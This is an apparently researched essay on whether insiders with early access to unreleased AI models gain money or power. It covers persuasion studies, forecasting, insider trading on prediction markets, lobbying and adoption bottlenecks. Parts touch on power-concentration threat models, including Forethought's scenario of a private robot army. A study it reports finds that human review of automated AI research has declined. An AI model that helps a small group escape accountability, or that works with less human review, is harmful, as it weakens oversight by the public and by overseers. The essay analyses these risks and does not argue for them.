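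The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them strong reasons to try hard.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
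| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. This reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, calculated slightly differently from the table.

The AI won mainly because it could produce more information. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Public models can already write faster than anyone can read, so a private model probably can't gain much by writing faster.

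The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The result may not carry over to large donations, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier.

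The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. The human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. Someone who wanted to influence an election this way would need to reach people shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them.

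All the AI models in these experiments were available to the public. The results show that AI can out-persuade skilled people by text, but not that insiders can out-persuade outsiders who also use AI.

### Whether a better model persuades better

A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), examined what makes a model persuasive by having 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models.

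Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, compared with an average effect of 9.4 points. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. Among finished models from companies such as OpenAI and xAI, the study found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness.

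Outsiders can use some of the most effective persuasion techniques. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most. Using it to choose replies raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

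A developer could also train a model specifically to persuade and keep it private. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that privileged access to such training could give powerful actors a substantial advantage. But their method added only about 0.6 points to models that companies had already finished. It also needed 56,283 conversations with measured effects on opinion, which a wealthy campaign could collect by paying participants. An insider's advantage in persuasion would therefore depend on the company having found a better training method, and a higher score on general tests would be weak evidence that it had.

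Changing people's opinions may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The eight persuasion strategies they tried raised signing by 16 to 24 points. The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Since every strategy worked fairly well, the researchers suggest that the main difficulty may be getting people to talk to the AI at all.

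### How many votes a better model could win

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot. They placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to do so. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages.

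The number of people a campaign persuades is roughly

people contacted × share who have a conversation × share persuaded

In one of the study's survey experiments, a conversation raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. If a campaign showed the advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, it would get about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. Chen and colleagues count these as votes, but many people who change their minds about one policy would still vote for the same candidate. They also assume that people who respond to an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants.

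Campaigns that texted voters in 2026 had similar response rates. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a congressional candidate in West Virginia sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. A Democratic firm sent over 3 million and got about 35,000, or 1.2%. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a group supporting the winner of Wisconsin's Supreme Court election used an AI company to message more than a million voters, which led to just over 10,000 conversations. These figures come from campaigns and the companies they hire, which have reason to make the results look good.

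The table shows what a private model might add for every million people a campaign contacts. It assumes a 1% response rate and raises the 5-point effect by the same proportions that the *Science* study found for larger models and for different post-training.

| Situation | Have a conversation | Persuaded in conversation | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 1% | 5% | 500 |
| Private model with ten times the training computation | 1% | 5.8% | 580 |
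| Private model with much better post-training | 1% | 7% | 700 |
| Public model, but twice as many people respond | 2% | 5% | 1,000 |

The formula multiplies three numbers, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, but some have much more room to grow than others. The response rate could in theory rise a hundredfold, whereas the private models in the table are at most 40% more persuasive than the public one. Reach is therefore the limiting factor.

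Free use of a company's computers would not help much either. Chen and colleagues spent about five cents per conversation on running the model and at least $2 on finding someone to talk to it.

An extra 200 votes can decide a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But a campaign can often find votes more easily in other ways. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* reports a study in which ordinary campaign texts raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points, or 2,500 extra voters per million. A campaign could send such texts mainly to its own supporters.

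### The audience a developer already has

AI companies already have an audience. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), and some ask them about candidates. One voter in West Virginia spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT.

A developer could use its chatbot to change some of these people's votes. After talking to a bot programmed to persuade them, about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States changed how they said they would vote, according to AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). A developer would have to be much subtler to avoid notice. But if its chatbot discussed an election with 10 million people and changed one vote in 200, that would be 50,000 votes, far more than a better private model could add to a texting campaign.

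But this power comes from controlling a popular public product, as with Musk's changes to Grok, and doesn't require an unreleased model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could have it even if everyone had equal access to the best AI, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Mainly executives have this power, since an ordinary employee would have to alter the product without colleagues noticing. Outsiders could test the product for bias, but they might miss a subtle bias because companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources.

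Reach matters much less to someone who wants to persuade a few important people. The chief executive of an AI company can already get a meeting with a minister, and a private model could help prepare the arguments. However, the experiments involved ordinary people talking to strangers online, so they don't show how well AI would persuade officials, who have their own advisers and are less willing to read 300-word replies.

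### Advice needs only one listener

An insider could also ask a private model which company to buy, what a rival will do next or when to call an election. The model doesn't have to be popular or known to anyone else. Advice leaves no direct trace outside the developer's records, whereas a persuasion campaign leaves transcripts on thousands of phones.

Advice is worth most to people who already have power. If better advice raises someone's chance of making the right choice by 5 percentage points, it is worth $50 on average when $1,000 depends on the decision and $50 million when $1 billion does. An engineer and a chief executive could ask the same model the same question, but only the chief executive could act on the answer. This is one reason Forethought worries about leaders with exclusive access.

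An insider may also get bad advice and trust it. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society, told NPR that voters may leave a chatbot conversation more confident without having learned much about the world. Executives could have the same problem, particularly with a helpful-only model, which may be more likely to suggest overoptimistic plans.

### What forecasting tournaments show

Good strategic advice depends partly on forecasting skill, which researchers can measure. Forecasting tests are also hard to cheat on because nobody knows the answers yet.

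AI has improved at forecasting faster than expected. In February the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On September 5 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI about level with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. An earlier study found that superforecasters' predictions of events 300 days away were as reliable as regular forecasters' predictions of events 60 days away.

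Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares AI tournament wins to exhibition matches and argues that they don't prove AI equals the best humans.

Start-ups and hobbyists, rather than the developers of frontier models, built the best forecasting systems by combining released models from several companies and adding better data and tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialised systems. If so, an insider who only asked a private model three or four months ahead of public ones would probably get worse forecasts than an outsider with a specialised system. Hedge funds already buy such forecasts, and the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are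 betting on AI to predict the future*.

An insider could do better by adding the same tools to the private model. No developer appears to have published a comparison of an unreleased model with the best public forecasting systems, though a company could easily make one by entering its private model in a tournament.

Advice also requires forecasting the effects of a decision, which is harder than forecasting events. A minister, for example, wants to know how a new tax would affect the economy. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at this kind of question. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters.

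### Advice in business, politics and war

Few experiments have measured whether people who follow AI advice end up better off. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and gave some of them an adviser based on GPT-4. On average, the adviser had no effect on their businesses. Those who had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse, perhaps because they chose or applied the advice less well. The model is now very old, but the result fits the idea that advice most helps people already in a strong position.

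Meta's work on Cicero, which the company described in *Science* in 2022, is probably the closest thing to a test of an AI's political strategy. Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average. However, Diplomacy has seven players, fixed rules and a known list of legal moves, while a politician may not know who else is involved.

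No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI advice helps a politician gain power, a government get a better treaty or a general win a war. The claim that private models give insiders a decisive strategic advantage therefore rests on evidence about related skills, such as forecasting, mathematics and winning games.

### Whether a small edge adds up

Someone who makes slightly better decisions for long enough could end up far ahead. Suppose that each major decision leaves an insider 1% better off than a rival. After n decisions, the insider is ahead by a factor of

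1.01^n

With one such decision a week, this is only 1.16 after 15 weeks, which is roughly how long Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before the public got a similar model. After 100 weeks it is 2.7. A single private model therefore gives an insider too little time for a small edge to add up to much, but insiders who always get the next model early could keep their edge for years.

Rivals also get better advice over time. If public AI and human advisers improved each of the rival's decisions by 0.8%, the insider would be only about 22% ahead after 100 decisions.

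Luck can easily hide a small edge. If an insider makes the right choice 55% of the time and a rival 50% of the time, the rival will still have made more right choices about a third of the time after 15 independent decisions each. After 300 decisions each, that chance falls to about 10%. A trader may make 300 decisions in a month, but a head of government rarely makes that many important ones in a term, and a single bad one can end a career.

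An edge in judgement is most likely to add up in work that involves many similar decisions with quick results. It would also be greater against someone without good advisers or good AI, such as a small supplier negotiating a contract with the company that built the model.

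## Knowing early: financial and political uses

An insider can profit from an unreleased model without using it. News that a launch is a week away, or that a training run has gone badly, could move share prices, and an employee who learns it early needs only a brokerage account to trade on it. Executives can use the same information to decide when to lobby for a law and which officials to talk to.

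Someone can also use a private model without knowing any secret. An engineer might ask it to study companies' published accounts and then buy shares on its advice. The engineer would have better analysis than other investors, but no confidential facts about the companies.

### What a few days' warning is worth

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1, and investors feared that AI developers would need fewer Nvidia chips than expected.

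Selling short means betting on a fall by selling borrowed shares and buying them back later. A trader who sold $100,000 of Nvidia shares short at the closing price on Friday, January 24, would have made about $17,000 by Monday evening. But DeepSeek had released R1 a week before that Monday, on January 20. If an insider had told the trader about R1 a few days before its release, the trader could have sold short at $137.71 on January 17, the last trading day before it came out.

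| Trader buys the shares back at the close on | Price | Result on $100,000, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| January 24 | $142.62 | Loss of $3,600 |
| January 27 | $118.42 | Gain of $14,000 |
| January 28 | $128.99 | Gain of $6,300 |

The trader would have been right about the release and still lost money for most of the week. Put options can multiply the gain from a fall, but a trader who bought ordinary ones with a strike price near the market price and a January 24 expiry would have lost everything paid for them.

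Anyone could download R1 during that week, so outsiders could profit if they realised before Monday how other investors would react. Similarly, in early February 2026, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16% in a day, a few days after Anthropic released a legal add-on for Claude.

Prediction markets suit an insider better, because traders there can bet directly on a launch date and don't have to guess what investors will make of the model. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens. If it costs c dollars and the trader correctly puts the probability at p, the expected profit on a stake of S dollars is

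S × (p/c − 1)

If a contract that pays $1 if a model launches by Friday costs 25 cents, and an employee is 95% sure of the launch, a $10,000 stake has an expected profit of $28,000. But prediction markets are often small, so a large bet would raise the price and might attract attention.

### Bets on launch dates

OpenAI dismissed an employee for insider trading on prediction markets, as WIRED first reported in February 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the WIRED report. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI confirmed that its policies forbid this, but did not name the employee or describe the trades.

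Other evidence suggests that the employee may not have been the only insider placing bets. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts that had bet on events at OpenAI. Thirteen new accounts on the prediction market Polymarket bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its browser. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 2025, and four accounts that had bet on OpenAI releasing a new model by the 13th made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

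Nobody has publicly linked these accounts to OpenAI staff. An analyst who searches thousands of bets for suspicious winners will also find some who were just lucky, and a friend of an employee could have placed other winning bets.

The largest known case at a frontier developer concerns search data rather than an AI model. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. He allegedly bet on which people and topics Google would list as the most searched of 2025, and prosecutors say he had seen the data. However, Dubach writes in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the same account had earlier made over $150,000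 by correctly predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0.

For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), Semafor asked more than 100 companies and other organisations about their policies and found that few had explicit rules. OpenAI, an exception, had banned such bets shortly before it dismissed the employee. Companies that run prediction markets can also punish insiders. Kalshi, a competitor of Polymarket, suspended one of the YouTube star MrBeast's video editors for two years and fined him $20,000 over about $4,000 of trades, according to Fortune (2026).

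### Expertise and secrets

Former employees can also profit, often lawfully, from what they learned at an AI company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who left OpenAI in April 2024, published a widely read series of essays on AI progress that June and then started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that by August 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year.

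We know of no evidence that the fund has used OpenAI's secrets. Its founder had published his main argument, that AI would keep improving quickly and need enormous amounts of computing power and electricity, so any investor could have acted on it. His time at OpenAI may have made him more confident in the argument, and it probably helped him attract investors.

The law distinguishes general understanding from particular confidential facts. A former researcher can buy shares in power companies because she understands why training needs so much electricity, but not because she remembers an unannounced contract for a data centre. In practice she may find it hard to separate the two, and a court would too.

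### What the law forbids

American law restricts trading on material, non-public information. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may not happen, such as a launch, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

Company insiders may not trade their own company's shares on such information. The misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. O'Hagan* in 1997, extends the law to people who trade in other companies' shares. Under this theory, a person commits fraud by secretly trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it. O'Hagan was a lawyer who bought shares in a company that his firm's client was planning to take over.

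*SEC v. Panuwat* extended insider trading liability to an employee who used his company's secret to trade in another company. Matthew Panuwat worked for the drug company Medivation. In August 2016 he learned that Pfizer was about to buy it, and within minutes he bought options on Incyte, a similar company that had no part in the deal. Incyte's shares rose when the takeover became public, and he made about $107,000. In April 2024 a jury found him liable in a civil case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. The SEC relied partly on Medivation's policy, which told employees not to use its secrets to trade in other listed companies.

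The case matters for AI companies because much of what their staff know could affect other companies' share prices. An OpenAI engineer who bet against Thomson Reuters before the launch of a legal product could face the same charge. So could an Anthropic employee who bought shares in a chip maker before a big order became public.

The misappropriation theory protects the owner of the information, not the investor on the other side of the trade. If a developer bet against Thomson Reuters before launching its own legal product, it would be using its own secret, so it would generally breach no duty under this theory. Agreements with business partners or laws against market manipulation could still restrict it. We know of no frontier developer that has made such a trade. Still, the law restrains employees far more than it restrains the company, which has the most information and money.

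The engineer who only asked a private model to analyse published accounts is harder to classify legally. Trading on one's own analysis of public information is normally lawful, but the engineer's employer could argue that the model's output belonged to the company. No court appears to have decided such a case.

The law on prediction markets is less settled. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, argues that the bets on Google's search rankings were swaps, which it oversees. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) explains that the authorities are applying a version of the misappropriation theory, which they had first used on Polymarket trades a month earlier, against a soldier accused of using classified information to bet. The law firm adds that wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain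 money or property, so prosecutors stressed that Google's rankings had commercial value before their release. They could probably make a similar argument about an AI model's launch date.

Commodity law has traditionally tolerated trading on private knowledge more than share-trading law has. A farmer, for example, may sell wheat futures because she knows that her own harvest will be large. A prosecutor therefore has to show that the trader broke a duty. In the Google case, much of the evidence is the order in which Spagnuolo allegedly opened internal data and placed his bets, and someone who heard a launch date in conversation would leave no such record.

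### What Anthropic's listing changes

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first listed company whose main business is frontier AI, though Google and Meta had been publicly traded for years. Its shares opened at $111.50, above the $83 offer price, and later traded around $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Until then, an employee with important news could not trade the company's own shares on a stock exchange. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's workforce at about 5,300.

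Anthropic restricts when its employees can sell their shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. They can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most will have to sell through plans under SEC Rule 10b5-1, which fix the number of shares, price and date in advance. Listed companies usually expect this only of senior staff. Many Anthropic employees will also have to wait 60 days between making a plan and the first sale, twice the legal minimum.

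The 60-day wait would stop someone from selling in response to a bad test result that morning, but it protects less against someone who knows things months ahead. Shlegeris estimates that insiders have a 2.5-month lead in knowledge, and Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for more than three months before the public got a similar model. An employee who already knew a material secret when making the plan would be breaking the law, but that would be hard to prove.

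One purpose of the plans is to let executives discuss sensitive matters more openly with staff, so more people may learn the company's secrets because fewer can trade on them. The plans cover only Anthropic's own shares. Staff who wanted to bet on a supplier or a launch date would be subject to the company's other rules and the general law.

Safety decisions could now move the share price as well. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced its delay in training the next model. Anyone who knew about the delay beforehand had information that many investors would have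 wanted. The public record does not show when Anthropic decided on the delay, and there is no sign that anyone traded on it.

### Choosing when to lobby and whom to brief

A listed company may share important news with selected officials before announcing it publicly, though it may not do the same for selected investors. Members of Congress and their staff may not trade on what they learn this way, but the company can still use the briefing to influence them.

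Lying to federal officials is a crime in the United States, but a company is largely free to choose which facts to tell them and when. Its lobbying reports list its spending and the bills it lobbied on, but not what its staff demonstrated in meetings.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe shows how rules can lag behind the models a company already has. In September 2022, it sent European Union officials a paper, as *TIME* revealed the following June. In it, OpenAI argued against treating general-purpose AI as high-risk by default and said that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 the month before, so its staff already had the successor to the model the officials were considering. The company was still finding out what GPT-4 could do, and it might have made the same argument about both models.

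A company can also choose which level of government to tell about an unreleased model. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very large models to take steps to prevent catastrophic harm, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. That summer it had reportedly shown federal national security officials the project that became o1. California's legislature passed the bill at the end of August, two weeks before the public saw o1, and the governor vetoed it in late September. Security officials had good reason to see the model regardless of OpenAI's position on the bill, but there is no public sign that OpenAI also showed it to California's legislators.

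Altman's demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra in July 2026 also came before the public could test the model. OpenAI did not yet know how dangerous Astra was, so even a frank briefing could have left out the most important fact.

Foreknowledge could be especially useful to a company that helps write the rules. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, which Altman called "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", as Mills reports. The proposal uses log-perplexity, and OpenAI knows better than any official how its next model will score on that measure. A company in that position could suggest a limit that its own model would meet but a rival's would not. We have no evidence that OpenAI did this, and it made doing so easier to spot by publishing its scores.

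How much early knowledge of a model helps in politics depends on timing. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act, much longer than any known lag between internal and public models, so legislators had several chances to learn what new models could do. Knowing a few weeks early matters more just before a vote, a veto or the final choice of a regulatory threshold.

### When insiders misjudge their own product

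Insiders may know a launch date and still be unable to predict how many people will use the product. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some employees bet on how many users it would have in the first week. *The Atlantic* later reported that the highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

Insiders can also misjudge whether outsiders already know what they know. OpenAI said little about its early work on training models to reason step by step, but Shlegeris has heard that the company wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the technique. An employee who shared that assumption would have seen no reason to trade on the information.

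This is a good objection to the idea that insiders can reliably predict markets or public opinion. It is weaker against bets on launch dates, where an employee only has to know the company's plans. But those plans can change. An employee who had bet in mid-September on an October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra would have lost the stake when OpenAI cancelled the launch. The few people who make the final decision, or hear of it just before the announcement, can bet most safely.

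## What stands between a private capability and real-world power

An employee who bets on a launch date needs little more than inside information and some money, but most other uses of private access require more. A company whose model designs a promising drug still has to test it on patients, and a campaign with excellent arguments has to find voters who will listen. A conversion bottleneck is anything other than AI capability that someone needs to turn that capability into money, influence or force, and that limits how fast they can do so.

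### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument that such bottlenecks will dominate. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but to take effect at a similar pace, over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products on it, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the paper list what limits the speed of these stages, including unreliable models, the time people need to learn new tools, safety requirements and slow-moving institutions. A private model is a capability that has not yet become a product, so an insider who wants to use it outside the company still faces most of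 these delays.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so a better technical design can't remove them. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the mid-20th century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. They made this argument in reply to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. He was surprised that they had said so little about AI improving itself.

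They also rejected the claim that people are adopting AI unusually fast. Hundreds of millions of people can get a new capability on the day a company adds it to a chatbot, but most don't use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, disputes their measures of adoption and argues that AI could be abnormal even without a sudden take-off.

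Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claims look weaker now than when they made them. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting. A year later, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude was leading a quarter of the company's AI research, and an AI had won the Metaculus Cup. Neither result refutes the claims outright, since people still supervised Claude's work and one tournament is weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did learn to improve itself.

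### Why a faster model may barely help

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how slow steps limit the benefit of speeding up the others. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster.

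Insiders gain less than this because their rivals have AI too. The table is based on assumed speeds: a public model does its share of the work ten times as fast as people, and a private model does it twenty times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up with the public model | Overall speed-up with the private model | Insiders' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 5% |
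| 80% | 3.6 | 4.2 | 17% |
| 95% | 6.9 | 10.3 | 49% |
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 100% |

A private model that is twice as fast therefore gives insiders only a small lead unless AI does nearly all the work. Insiders would gain more from a model that could do more tasks. If the private model were no faster than the public one but could do 90% of the work instead of 80%, insiders would finish in 19 days and outsiders would take 28, or 47% longer.

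The law assumes that people do the remaining steps as before. In practice they may find ways to shorten or skip them.

### What happened when programmers sped up

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that most of the gains from AI programming tools disappeared before the software reached users. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The gains disappeared even though programming should have fewer bottlenecks than most work, because AI is especially good at it and the product needs no factory.

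| What they measured | Increase with all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps did not increase.

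Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI's output substitutes for human effort at the next stage, such as reviewing the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code was useless without extra reviewing, and a high one that code could easily take the place of reviewing. If AI multiplies the amount of code by x, reviewers work as before and both count equally, output changes by a factor of

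(½x⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, while unlimited code raises it by only 26%. So if a public model already doubles the code that outsiders write, a private model could put insiders at most 4% ahead at this stage. The equal weights are an assumption. The estimate comes mainly from public projects and may not hold inside an AI company, where staff can use much of their code without releasing it.

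*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Ten months later, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. A pull request, the study's measure of output, is a proposed change that colleagues can review before adding it to the shared code. Other things at the company changed too, and the researchers' main estimate of AI's own effect is 1.46 times. The researchers regard the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average because the company put no limit on developers' spending on AI.

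The company partly removed the review bottleneck by accepting less human review. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as AI reviewed more of them. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although this measure misses many kinds of defect.

Something similar may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects, human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially strong signs of automation, people reviewed fewer than 30% of changes, compared with about half in early 2024. But the gap in review between ordinary AI-assisted changes and other changes disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may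 account for much of it.

Profits show an even weaker effect than software releases. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 80% of respondents said AI made them personally more productive. Only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, essentially unchanged from the 39% that Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported the year before. These figures are respondents' impressions, and they don't show whether the firms that benefited gained more than they had a year earlier.

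### Computing power, capital and factories

Limited computing power constrains even organisations that have a good model. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of only about 1.7. In McKinsey's survey, about one respondent in five said running costs had constrained their use of AI. Frontier developers have far more computing power, but they must divide it among customers, training runs and any private projects. Hacking needs little computing power, so the shortage hardly affects it.

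Capital can buy computing power, equipment and skilled staff, so a rich insider can get past several bottlenecks at once. An ordinary employee would have to raise the money, which is difficult because investors will want to see the model and the company will want to keep it secret. A developer's leaders can get funding much more easily, though they have to justify large purchases to their board and investors.

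Money can't make physical production happen immediately. Forethought accepts that building a significant military force today takes many people a long time, which makes it visible. Its scenario for a private army depends on AI that can design weapons and robots that can build them. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which might fall below $1 if companies made enough of them. But Forethought also says that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

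### Experiments and data

A model can suggest thousands of experiments in a day, but cells still take days to grow. People also need practical skill to carry out the model's instructions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the participants who used them worked under looser safeguards, similar to an insider's.

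Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When the researchers combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

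The models dated from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much better. The newer models would probably make fewer of the errors that held participants back in molecular cloning, where the AI often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. They might help less with physical problems such as clumsy handling or contaminated samples.

Like experimental results, data can be scarce because someone has to act and wait to see what happens. Davidson told AXRP that he expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at programming or mathematics. The outcome of a political plan depends on a complicated society, and nobody can rerun the same year with a different plan. A government or large company has better private records of what worked, so it may get more useful advice from an ordinary model than an engineer gets from an unreleased one.

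### Permission, organisations and other people

Regulation slows down anyone who needs permission, such as a drug company or a bank. Criminals don't seek permission, so regulation delays lawful uses of a private model more than criminal ones. An insider could therefore misuse a capability years before an honest business can sell it.

Organisations also take time to change. In the study by He and colleagues, AI raised output by about 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. A small group that builds its project around AI from the start may therefore avoid some of the delays a ministry or an old company would face.

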